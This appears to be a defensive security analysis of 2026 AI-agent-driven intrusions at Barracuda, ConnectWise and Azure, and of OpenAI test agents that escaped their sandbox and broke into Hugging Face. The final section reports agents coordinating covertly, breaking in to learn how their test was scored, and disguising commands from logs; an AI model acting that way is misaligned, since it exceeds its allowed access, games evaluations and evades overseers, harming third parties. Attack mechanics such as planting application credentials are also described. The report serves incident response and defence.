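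Central monitoring costs little compared with an investigation, but it is still a real burden for a small company. A central analyst also won't know that the export job always runs at three in the morning, so account teams have to stay involved. They should be able to explain an alert, but not to close one about credentials until someone has compared it with the other accounts.

### Stolen keys that pay for more theft

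Kjoelen mentions another possible motive at Barracuda. Some of the secrets the attacker could reach were credentials for AI services, and the vendor whose environment the attacker had entered was an AI company.

Amazon published findings on this kind of theft on 13 November. It runs a network of decoy servers called MadPot, some of which imitate services that provide access to language models. Between 3 October and 5 November, attackers' agents sent the decoys requests that contained the agents' working memory. Amazon could therefore read the agents' instructions and their own reports of what they had achieved.

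In the largest campaign, the agents looked for AI applications exposed to the internet, took the keys stored in them and checked which worked. The operators pooled the working keys and used them to run the language models behind the next searches, so companies that lost keys were in effect paying for attacks on other companies. The agents favoured gateways, which hold keys for several AI providers in one place, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*.

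Amazon had watched some of this itself but knew about the rest only from the agents' records.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| Agents contacted the decoys and revealed their instructions | Amazon captured the requests |
| The agents had hundreds of targets | The agents' records name them; Amazon warns that not every target was necessarily breached |
| The agents stole working keys from particular companies | The agents' records; Amazon could not verify results on systems outside its monitoring |
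| The operators used ARTEX | Amazon's assessment, with moderate confidence |
| The operators were separate groups linked to China | Amazon's assessment, with moderate confidence, from the language of the prompts, time zones, targets and tools |

The second and third rows need caution because an agent can record a success that never happened. It might mistake an error page for a database, or record a fake key from a decoy as a real one. Amazon sensibly notified AWS customers that might have been affected. A customer that was notified should replace the key at once, but it shouldn't tell its own customers that a theft is confirmed if the only evidence is an agent's notes.

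Barracuda's intrusion happened during the same weeks, but so did many others. The timing makes theft of AI credentials a plausible motive but does not establish it.

Attackers' interest in these systems seems to be growing. Attempts to exploit known flaws in AI tools rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to AWS figures in Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*. The targets were decoys, so the figures measure how often attackers try, not how often they succeed. AWS believes the attackers mainly want to obtain cloud credentials and use AI services at someone else's expense.

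### Which controls would have mattered

Retiring the vendor's key would have prevented this entry. Companies were supposed to do that long before they had agents. Barracuda itself had warned in February about vendor accounts that stay active after a contract ends, in a threat report described in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding the same gaps in security programs* (2026). In one case in the report, a ransomware gang had used such an account to get in. According to the report, 66% of incidents in 2025 involved a supplier or other third party, up from 45% a year earlier.

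Other controls could have stopped the attack at a later stage or warned Barracuda earlier. The effects in the table are estimates because Barracuda hasn't published the key's full permissions.

| Control | Likely effect on 1 November |
|---|---|
| Retire the key when the project ends | The first request fails |
| Accept the key only from the vendor's network | The first request fails, unless the attacker is working from inside that network |
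| Limit the key to the project's own data | The key works but opens no stored secrets |
| Put a decoy credential among the stored secrets | An alarm sounds when the attacker tries it |
| Test Barracuda's own agents for prompt injection | None |

A case at Cloudflare supports the second row. An attacker obtained a token that was connected to a compromised build environment and had no limits on where or how often it could be used. Columbus Post reports that investigators saw about 400 requests for database copies within an hour, though Cloudflare didn't confirm that any succeeded.

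Decoys deserve more attention because agents like these try nearly everything they find. At Barracuda, they followed up every credential. Clubic reports that on one of AWS's decoys, an agent tested a fake cloud credential within ten seconds of finding it. A human intruder might have stopped to wonder whether it was a trap. A fake key costs almost nothing, and false alarms should be rare because no employee or program has a reason to use it. A fake key would not have stopped the attacker, but Barracuda could have started its response on Sunday instead of Wednesday.

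Reed recommends replacing vendor-held keys every 60 to 90 days. This is a useful backstop, but a key can keep working after the vendor has finished. If a vendor finished at the end of June, a 90-day schedule would disable its last key by the end of September. If it finished in September, the key could still work on 1 November. Cancelling the key on the vendor's last day prevents this, and temporary credentials would have left nothing lasting in the vendor's configuration file.

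Reed also advises companies to authorise the first containment step in advance, so that whoever is on duty can disable a key without waiting for approval. This is especially worthwhile for a former vendor's key, since disabling it shouldn't interrupt anyone's work. Companies can't count on quick outside help. McCarthy and Ramati say requests to Wiz's incident response team have tripled. Wiz sells that help and so has an interest in reporting high demand, but the increase is plausible after a month of such attacks.

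The vendor could also have shortened the incident. It was breached in October, and Barracuda learned of the intrusion on 4 November. The date the vendor discovered its breach is not public, so it may have reported it promptly. A notice clause like the one suggested for provider-run agents would suit such a vendor too. The duty to give notice should continue after the project ends, for as long as the vendor might still have a key.

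### Vendor keys in an agent permission review

One reason to include vendor keys in the review is that an agent can do as much with a vendor's key as with the company's own. AI projects also seem likely to leave forgotten keys, because companies try many products and abandon some after a few weeks. The reviewer is already tracing credentials and what they can reach, so adding the vendors' keys takes little extra work.

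The argument against is that a review of agents starts with a list of agents, and a finished project no longer has an agent to list. A reviewer could examine and approve every agent at Barracuda without finding this key. The key is also just as useful to an attacker whether the vendor had used it for an AI agent or for a monthly spreadsheet. A company that checked only its AI vendors would leave the same kind of key with its payroll provider.

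The second argument is stronger. Vendor keys belong in a list of all machine identities, which the company should maintain whether or not it uses agents. The agent review can draw on that list. For each key held outside the company, the list should include the responsible employee, the vendor's security contact, and the key's expiry date. The expiry date matters most because it takes effect even if the responsible employee has left and everyone else has forgotten the project.

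An agent review could still catch some of these keys by accident. If Barracuda's reviewers had looked for credentials that an agent could read in the analytics system, they might have found and removed the source-code token. The attacker would still have got in with the vendor's key, but would have needed another way to reach the code.

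## ConnectWise, October 2026: one vendor's access to many customers' tenants

A few weeks before the Barracuda incident, intruders obtained a credential for Cloud Backup, a product of the American software company ConnectWise. Unlike the vendor's key used at Barracuda, which worked at only one company, this credential worked at a great many. Customers had already allowed Cloud Backup to read and change their email and files.

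Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), dated 21 October, attributes the attack to Storm-0940, which Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Microsoft also lists Storm-0940 among the groups that use ARTEX, the attack framework Barracuda recognised. Relying partly on intelligence from Microsoft, ConnectWise said the same day that a group aligned with the Chinese state appeared to be responsible.

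### How one credential came to work in many tenants

ConnectWise sells mainly to managed service providers (MSPs), outside firms that run IT for small and medium-sized companies. Its Cloud Backup product copies the email, files and Teams chats of the MSPs' clients so that staff can restore them after an accident or a ransomware attack.

Suppose an MSP sets up Cloud Backup for a dental practice:

1. An administrator of the practice's tenant sees a list of the permissions Cloud Backup wants and approves them. This is application consent.
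2. Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system, creates a service principal for Cloud Backup in the practice's tenant and attaches the permissions to it.
3. Each night, ConnectWise's servers present ConnectWise's own credential and ask to sign in to the practice's tenant.
4. Entra ID checks the credential, finds the service principal and issues a temporary access token, which the servers use to read the practice's mail.

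The practice never holds the credential, and ConnectWise uses the same one for every other customer. A thief who has it can repeat the last two steps in any tenant where an administrator once completed the first, but can't get into other tenants this way. Attackers also tried to get into 16 organisations in fields such as national security and critical minerals, most of which did not use ConnectWise, and failed because the application wasn't in their tenants.

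Multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone, doesn't help. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*, Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps explains that the credential belongs to the application, so there is no user to prompt.

Backup products had this weakness before ARTEX existed. In *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025), CISA warned that intruders may have taken application secrets from the backup vendor Commvault and used them to enter its customers' Microsoft 365 environments.

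### From failed passwords to a working credential

Much of the timing comes from Huntress, a security company that monitors smaller businesses, as reported in Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). The shutdown times come from ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–14 October | Storm-0940's infrastructure makes more than 151,000 failed attempts to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations |
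| 15 October, 06:13 to 08:34 | Someone signs in as Cloud Backup from a hosting provider's address, moving from tenant to tenant every few seconds |
| 15 October | ConnectWise starts investigating |
| 16 October | Huntress and ConnectWise warn customers |
| 17 October, 05:00 | ConnectWise shuts off Cloud Backup's access |
| 17 October, about 13:00 | It takes two related services offline |
| 28 October | Cloud Backup returns to service |

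The sweep took less than two and a half hours, but ConnectWise did not close off the credential until almost 47 hours after the first sign-in on this timeline.

By 19 October ConnectWise still didn't know how the credential had leaked. The password guessing doesn't explain the leak, because none of the guesses worked. Microsoft linked the two activities through shared indicators, and Huntress found that the address behind the sweep had also tried passwords at four law firms on 13 and 14 October.

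### What the published numbers count

Microsoft wrote in its post that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*. The news site CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying "to reach" the tenants, which a reader could easily take to mean 2,250 break-ins. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised.

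| Tenants | What happened there | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | Storm-0940 attempted to sign in | Microsoft |
| Almost 1,000 | Sign-in activity that Huntress connected with the incident | Huntress |
| More than 300 of those | A sign-in succeeded | Huntress |
| At least 162 | Huntress confirmed an unauthorised sign-in | Huntress |

Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* counts all the successful sign-ins as breached organisations. This may be right, but the sources disagree about where the wider activity came from. ITPro traces it to the attackers' address, whereas Help Net Security says it came from Microsoft's internal cloud network and that Huntress had not established whether the same operator was responsible. Cloud Backup normally runs in Microsoft's cloud, so some of those sign-ins could have been ordinary backups, which makes 162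 the safer figure.

Microsoft also gives a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute in its sentence about the 2,250 tenants. That rate probably describes the password guessing, which peaked at 2,900 failures per minute on 11 October. With the stolen application credentials, the agents made more than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes, according to *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* (Tom's Hardware). That is a little over 50 a minute, which is still far faster than a person could work.

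Microsoft says the group went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours multiple times. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that Microsoft saw no successful sign-in from the group's password guessing, so the group must have gained its privileges some other way. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) gives the three-hour figure directly after the password guessing, which suggests that the guessing led to the access.

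Nobody has confirmed what the attackers took, if anything. Huntress examined only one tenant in detail and found no sign that anyone had read email or files there. However, Microsoft doesn't log some kinds of reading by applications, so this finding isn't conclusive.

### Why a new credential for Cloud Backup was not enough

Hours before the main sweep, another ConnectWise application gave itself the most powerful role in one customer's tenant, global administrator. Within about five minutes it had added new credentials, valid until 2028, to two other applications that the customer trusted. One was a management tool for MSPs and the other was Huntress's own security product. ITPro quotes Huntress as saying it saw the same procedure in two tenants.

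An application's service principal can hold its own credentials, separate from the vendor's. When ConnectWise invalidated its credentials on 17 October, it stopped new sign-ins as its own applications in every tenant. Anyone holding the planted secrets could still sign in as the management tool or the security product, though each secret worked only in the tenant where the attackers had planted it. If the application's permissions allowed it, they could then add a secret to another application.

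A responder therefore has to check every application in the tenant, including those from vendors nobody suspects. Huntress has since removed the rogue credential it found, according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants*.

Tight permissions can stop this step. Microsoft (2026) describes an intruder called Storm-2949 who took over a service principal and tried to add credentials to it. The attempt failed for lack of permissions, though the intruder then compromised three more user accounts by other means.

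The possible harm goes beyond reading data. In September, Weizman and Mudi (2026) described in *Storm-3168* agent-driven attacks that used compromised service principals to explore Azure environments, obtain credentials and delete resources. Responders who find a compromised service principal need to check for missing resources as well as copied data, and replace any credentials it could have read.

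### Who could see and stop what

| Party | Could see | Could revoke |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise | Its own applications and backup systems, but nothing inside customers' tenants | Its shared credentials and certificates, and its applications' ability to sign in anywhere |
| Microsoft | Sign-ins across many tenants | An application's access throughout its identity system, though here ConnectWise acted |
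| Customer, or its MSP | Its own sign-in and audit logs | Its local copy of each application, along with planted credentials, roles and mailbox rules |

ConnectWise could stop sign-ins at thousands of customers with one action but couldn't tell any of them whether an intruder had been in their tenant. Customers could partly check this themselves, but they knew nothing about the pattern across tenants. Huntress could see part of that pattern because it was monitoring many customers at once.

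A customer didn't have to wait for ConnectWise. Once it heard Huntress's warning on 16 October, the sensible order was:

1. Disable the ConnectWise applications in the tenant, without deleting them, and save the logs. Disabling stops new sign-ins while leaving the application's permissions and credentials for investigators to examine.
2. Treat any access token issued earlier as usable until it expires. ConnectWise warned that its own shutdown had this limitation.
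3. Find and remove credentials that anyone had added to any application since 13 October.
4. Check administrator roles, application owners, new consents and mail-forwarding rules.
5. Investigate every identity that the intruder had changed or used, and repeat the search for each.
6. Reconnect the backup service last, after ConnectWise confirms that it is safe.

Some of the suspicious changes in the logs were probably not hostile. ConnectWise's Cloud Management applications had given themselves administrator roles in roughly 50 of the organisations Huntress monitors. Huntress thinks ConnectWise's own automation was probably responsible, because the events had the same software signature as the company's normal activity. ConnectWise hasn't confirmed this.

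Many small customers depended on their MSP to do this work. ConnectWise published a guide for MSPs and asked partners who sold through resellers to make sure it reached whoever administered each tenant. If a reseller didn't pass the guide on, the customer might see the backups were off but never look for planted credentials.

### What the shutdown cost

Cloud Backup was offline for about 11 days. No scheduled backups ran, and customers couldn't restore anything, at least in the first days. If an employee received a contract on 18 October and permanently deleted it on 20 October, no later backup could contain it.

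This was a bad time to lose backups, because anyone still using a planted credential might have been able to delete mail or files. There are no reports that this happened. ConnectWise said the existing archives remained encrypted and isolated, with no sign that anyone had touched them. It had also taken SaaS Security offline. That service monitors customers' tenants and sends alerts, so customers who relied on it lost one way to spot an intruder.

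The shutdown interrupted service for thousands of MSPs. The MSPs had to reconnect each tenant themselves, which took five to ten minutes, ConnectWise's chief technology officer says in an interview in *ConnectWise Aims To Get Cloud BackUp For Microsoft 365 Up And Running* (Burke, 2026). For an MSP with 100 clients, that meant 8 to 17 hours of work, not counting the search for planted credentials. The service was fully back on 28 October, according to *ConnectWise CTO* (Kovar, 2026).

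ConnectWise didn't know how the credential had leaked, so if it had replaced the credential and kept the service running, the new one could have leaked the same way. Given how much Cloud Backup could read and change, 11 days without backups was probably less harmful than risking another leak.

### Five minutes from a code search to a key vault

On 5 November Microsoft described a much faster theft. An AI agent searched public code on GitHub and found a client secret, which is a password for an application. It used the secret to sign in to Entra ID as a service principal, then started taking data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) reports that the agent went from starting its search to taking data in five minutes.

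The agent's first batch of requests to Key Vault failed because they used the wrong version of the interface. About 28 seconds later, the agent tried the correct version without human help and succeeded. Many scripts would have stopped at the error until a person fixed them.

Reports differ on whether this agent was part of ARTEX. Help Net Security includes the theft in an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. Microsoft's summary of its *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) attributes the searches for application secrets to ARTEX but doesn't mention the five-minute theft. The link is therefore likely but not certain.

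Other evidence suggests that agents find leaked secrets quickly. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for detecting such secrets, gave an ARTEX build a simulated repository containing nine credentials. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, including an AWS key that the simulated developer had deleted in the next revision. It started searching within 13 seconds even when nobody had asked it to look for credentials. The underlying model refused to use the credentials, so the test covers only the first part of such a theft.

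### Machine speed and a human alert queue

| Case | Start and end of the measurement | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Key Vault theft | Search of GitHub to the first data taken | 5 minutes |
| ConnectWise application at one customer | Becoming global administrator to planting credentials | About 5 minutes |
| Storm-0940, multiple instances | Initial targeting to privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| Campaign observed by Google | Planning to the theft of thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |

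The last case comes from Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute theft is not an average, and neither are the other times given here. Security companies have more reason to publicize a very fast attack than a slow one, so typical intrusions may well take longer.

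Suppose an alert appears one minute after a strange sign-in. An analyst opens it 20 minutes later, spends 10 minutes checking it and takes another 5 to get permission to disable the application. The company then disables it 36 minutes after the sign-in. That is about half an hour too late to stop the Key Vault theft, but more than two hours early enough to stop an intrusion that takes nearly three hours to reach privileged access.

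At the ConnectWise customer with the planted credentials, the analyst would also have arrived too late to prevent the attack, but could have removed the credentials half an hour after they appeared instead of leaving them usable until 2028. A slow response still limits the damage, although it leaves more to clean up than a fast one.

Real queues may be worse than this one. *Critical security intelligence for Azure and Microsoft 365 environments*, from the newsletter adversarylab (2025), cites research that security teams can handle only about half of their daily alerts, though this second-hand figure is only a rough guide. An application sign-in may not produce an alert at all. SC Media's *Botnet of 130,000 compromised devices targets Microsoft 365 accounts* reports that teams often overlook the logs for sign-ins without a user. Huntress told administrators to open the service principal log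 because the default view shows only sign-ins by people.

### Four ways to respond faster, and their costs

**Short-lived or managed credentials.** With a managed identity, Azure creates and replaces the credential, so developers don't need to put one in their code. This would have prevented the leak that started the Key Vault theft. It might not have helped ConnectWise, since nobody has established how its credential got out. The main drawback is the engineering time required, and some older applications can't use managed identities.

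Where an application still needs a secret, the company can limit how long it lasts. Even a one-hour secret leaves time for a five-minute theft, but a limit still helps because many leaked secrets are years old. SC Media's *Gemini hacked three companies* cites GitGuardian's finding that 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. A tenant-wide limit might also have blocked a secret lasting until 2028, but the attackers' application was a global administrator and could probably have changed the limit first.

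**Limits on where an application may sign in.** Cloud Backup normally connected from Microsoft's cloud, but the attackers connected from a hosting provider, so a rule allowing only the usual network would have blocked them. But at least until 2025, Microsoft offered location rules only for applications that a customer had registered itself, so ConnectWise's customers probably could not have set one for Cloud Backup. Such rules also need maintenance, because backups stop if the vendor moves its servers without telling its customers. They also would not have stopped the attacker in the campaign that Google observed, who worked from inside the victim's cloud and used its legitimate addresses.

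Software authorised in advance could automatically disable an application within seconds of a suspicious act. The drawback, as with automatic shut-off of a company's own agent, is false alarms. A rule disabling any application that gave itself an administrator role would have caught the attackers, but it would also have fired in the roughly 50 organisations where ConnectWise's automation was probably doing the same thing. Requiring an unfamiliar address as well would reduce false alarms but miss an attacker who had got inside ConnectWise's own cloud.

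The harm from a mistaken shutdown also depends on who acts. A customer that disables Cloud Backup by mistake loses one night's copies and can turn the application back on in the morning, but if ConnectWise disables it for everyone, thousands of MSPs lose the service. Customers can therefore automate the shutdown on weaker evidence than vendors should require. An MSP that acts for its clients should have their permission in the contract, including permission to interrupt backups overnight.

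In a useful joint exercise, the vendor would announce without warning that someone had stolen its application's credential. The MSP would then have to list the affected tenants, disable the application, find a secret the testers had planted and reconnect the service. This might take a few people on each side half a day. ConnectWise can't do this with every MSP, but it could rehearse with a dozen and publish the timings. Including a reseller would also show whether the instructions reach the customer.

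These four measures would work as well against a person with a script, or against whoever obtained Commvault's secrets in 2025, as against an AI agent. Agents strengthen the case for the automatic measures, because there may be no time to ask for approval.

The pattern of activity in the logs is more specific to agents. Microsoft (2024) found that a network that supplied Storm-0940 with passwords usually tried each account only once a day, which made the attempts hard to notice. In October 2026 the group averaged about 460 attempts per account over five days, and account lockouts stopped almost 98% of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed", though it expects that future ones may be quieter. A rule that flags bursts of varied requests and rapid retries could therefore work well now but less well next year.

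The easiest measure is to remove approvals that nobody needs. ConnectWise told MSPs to check customers with dormant connections to SkyKick, Cloud Backup's old name, because an approval can remain after a customer stops using the product. A permission review that lists outside applications as well as the company's own agents would find these approvals. Removing a dormant approval takes a few minutes, interrupts no backups, and stops the vendor's credential from working in that tenant.

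## Test agents that entered other organisations' systems

In the Barracuda and ConnectWise cases, the people running the agents meant to break in. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, without OpenAI's knowledge during a test of how well its models could attack software. Hugging Face had already announced an intrusion by an unknown attacker when OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

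The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. The agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

### Two companies investigating one incident

Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

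| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Test agents reach the internet |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shares them with other agents |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent obtains internal credentials from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent first runs its own commands on Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Last known activity at Hugging Face |
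| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the connection and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates OpenAI's first call to 16 July instead of 17 July. Either way, OpenAI called as a possible victim.

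The agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. They also copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers. According to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, they operated inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the notice of 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so it knew at least four days before OpenAI did. Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts had connected several signals. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests the first warnings may not have reached a responder promptly.

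OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned later agents that had attacked OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two. Its evidence also included an OpenAI server name, but this alone would not have identified the attacker, because intruders often send traffic through systems they have taken over.

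### Who could stop the agents

Hugging Face closed the flaws, revoked credentials and rebuilt its servers, but it could not stop the agents from looking for another way in. Only OpenAI could end the runs, and it did not know there was a reason to do so.

OpenAI credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity on its own systems. But many of the agents' runs also ended early on 12 July, and the outside researchers who later studied the incident don't know why. If those runs had continued, the incident might have been much harder for Hugging Face to handle.

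OpenAI ended the ExploitGym runs on 20 July but took several more days to stop its other work with the models. On 23 July it reported that all work with the main model family had been shut down. It stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, then found another version from the same family still running on 29 July. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests across the company by model, task or type of agent.

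### Three investigations

Hugging Face gave AI agents a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The agents reconstructed the sequence of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. It also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, who may submit the same text. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Running the model on its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

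OpenAI worked from its own logs and preserved files, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. It then invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found during six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the package service, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some found credentials and posted them for others to use, so ending one agent's run would not have stopped other agents from using the credentials it had already shared.

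The researchers analysed records of about 1,300 runs, including the models' written reasoning. This was too much for three people, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". The records were also imperfect, because in roughly 7% of those evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. This supports the Five Eyes advice to compare an agent's account with independent system logs.

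OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents broke in to get the test's solutions. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a similar explanation from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would reject answers they had not earned. Wijk and colleagues' explanation rests on more evidence, including the messages the agents sent each other.

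OpenAI asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Wijk and colleagues give the period as 26 June to 13 July, but say that nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so they did not check the company's account of what its staff knew and when. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

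According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to go further, with outsiders establishing which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. That could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a narrower first report to get the basic facts out sooner.

### How well AI agents investigate a compromised server

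Hugging Face's experience is encouraging, but it is one case described by the company itself. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on the same kind of work. The researchers attacked ten cloud servers, then gave the models a copy of each server's disk, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The models had to explain each intrusion and write a plan for repairing the server.

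Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions triggered alerts. A model could find traces of the rest only by searching the disk. Wang and colleagues divided the work into 280 checkpoints and scored each for detection and for the repair plan.

| Model | Detection | Repair plan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, on nine servers | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
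| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |

No model found and repaired every problem on any server. The models usually found what the alerts pointed to but often missed quieter changes, such as a hidden way for the attacker to return. Their plans tended to start with the right steps but leave out later ones. A model might recommend deleting a malicious file but not replacing the passwords the attacker had stolen, or not checking that the business application still worked. At Hugging Face, the agents had passed stolen credentials to one another, so failing to replace those credentials could have let them back in.

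Opus 4.7 comes first only because its average leaves out the tenth server, which the model refused to investigate. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its scores to 71.1% and 59.2%. A refusal would not help a company in the middle of an incident, so the lower figures may be the better guide. GLM-5.1, an earlier version of the model Hugging Face used, scored almost as well as the leaders and did not refuse.

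These scores should be read with some caution because three of the tested models also did the grading. Newer models may do better. The benchmark also covers one server at a time, whereas Hugging Face had to trace an intruder across several clusters. Still, the results support Hugging Face's advice to choose and test a model before an incident, and to have one that the company can run itself. A person should check the repair plan for credentials that nobody has replaced.

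### "Model behaviour" or "security incident"

When a test agent does something unexpected, staff may treat it as an interesting fault in the model or as a break-in. Researchers studying a fault will ask why the agent did it, and may change the task or the training. A security team will ask what the agent reached, revoke its credentials and consider who else needs to know. OpenAI had several chances to choose between these responses before the attack on Hugging Face.

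| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others, and forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network as part of an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of the package service | Opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked credentials; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

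The decision on 27 June is the clearest example of how labelling activity as a test can affect the response. A security tool raised the alert, and a network scan by an unknown party would normally look like the start of an intrusion. Responders traced the alert to a test of hacking ability, which probably made it seem less alarming. Two weeks later, agents in the same type of test were inside Hugging Face's systems.

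But the security label was not enough on 5 July. Responders repaired the server and reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog, the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not understand why the agents' message exchange mattered, so they let the tests resume before anyone had dealt with the exchange. They needed somebody who understood both the server and the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a period of missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

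OpenAI publicly described the break-in as a security incident, then added model behaviour as a second explanation without withdrawing the first. Its statement of 21 July has "security incident" in the title and describes "an unprecedented cyber incident". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not act as their developers intended, as much as a failure of security. The handling of the May and June warnings is better evidence than these statements that classification was a problem.

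The break-in meets the definition of an incident in NIST's Revision 3, even though the agents acted without malice, because they had no lawful authority to be in Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face still had to replace the same credentials and rebuild the same servers as it would have after a criminal attack.

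A company can avoid much of the argument if it classifies events by what the agent did. If an agent uses somebody else's credential, runs code on somebody else's system or reads data that isn't public, the company opens a security incident and brings in the researchers who know the model. If the agent only writes a plan to do these things, the researchers can handle it themselves, as long as they stop the run. But this rule may cause many false alarms at a laboratory running tens of thousands of agents, especially if agents often find expired passwords on public websites and try them.

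OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. It concluded that agents' behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". It is writing rules for who may pause a test, isolate a system, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. Software will read the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims for staff to be notified within 30 minutes of it detecting something worrying. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

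OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but nobody outside the company has checked it. Agents that can disguise their commands might also learn to write less revealing reasoning.

### Medicare and WorkOS

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on the day it discovered the link. OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. OpenAI knew about this by August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September.

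| Affected party | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI told them | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, about the flaw in its software | 5 July | 6 July | 1 day |
| Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | None |
| Australian government | August | 10 September | 10 to 40 days |

The government received the notice between ten and fifteen weeks after the access. By then, some logs of the agents' activity might have expired. The portal's operators could have blocked the agents in June if they had recognised them, but only OpenAI could have ended the runs. By August the agents' activity had probably ended, and the remaining task was to find out what they had seen.

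The dates don't show why OpenAI waited. It may have been checking whether the access was serious, or nobody may have had the job of sending the notice. The delay alone doesn't prove that OpenAI had treated the access as a model behaviour issue. Hugging Face had an advantage because it had already announced an intrusion and OpenAI needed its help. A victim that hasn't noticed an intrusion can't ask about it, so it depends more on a notification procedure.

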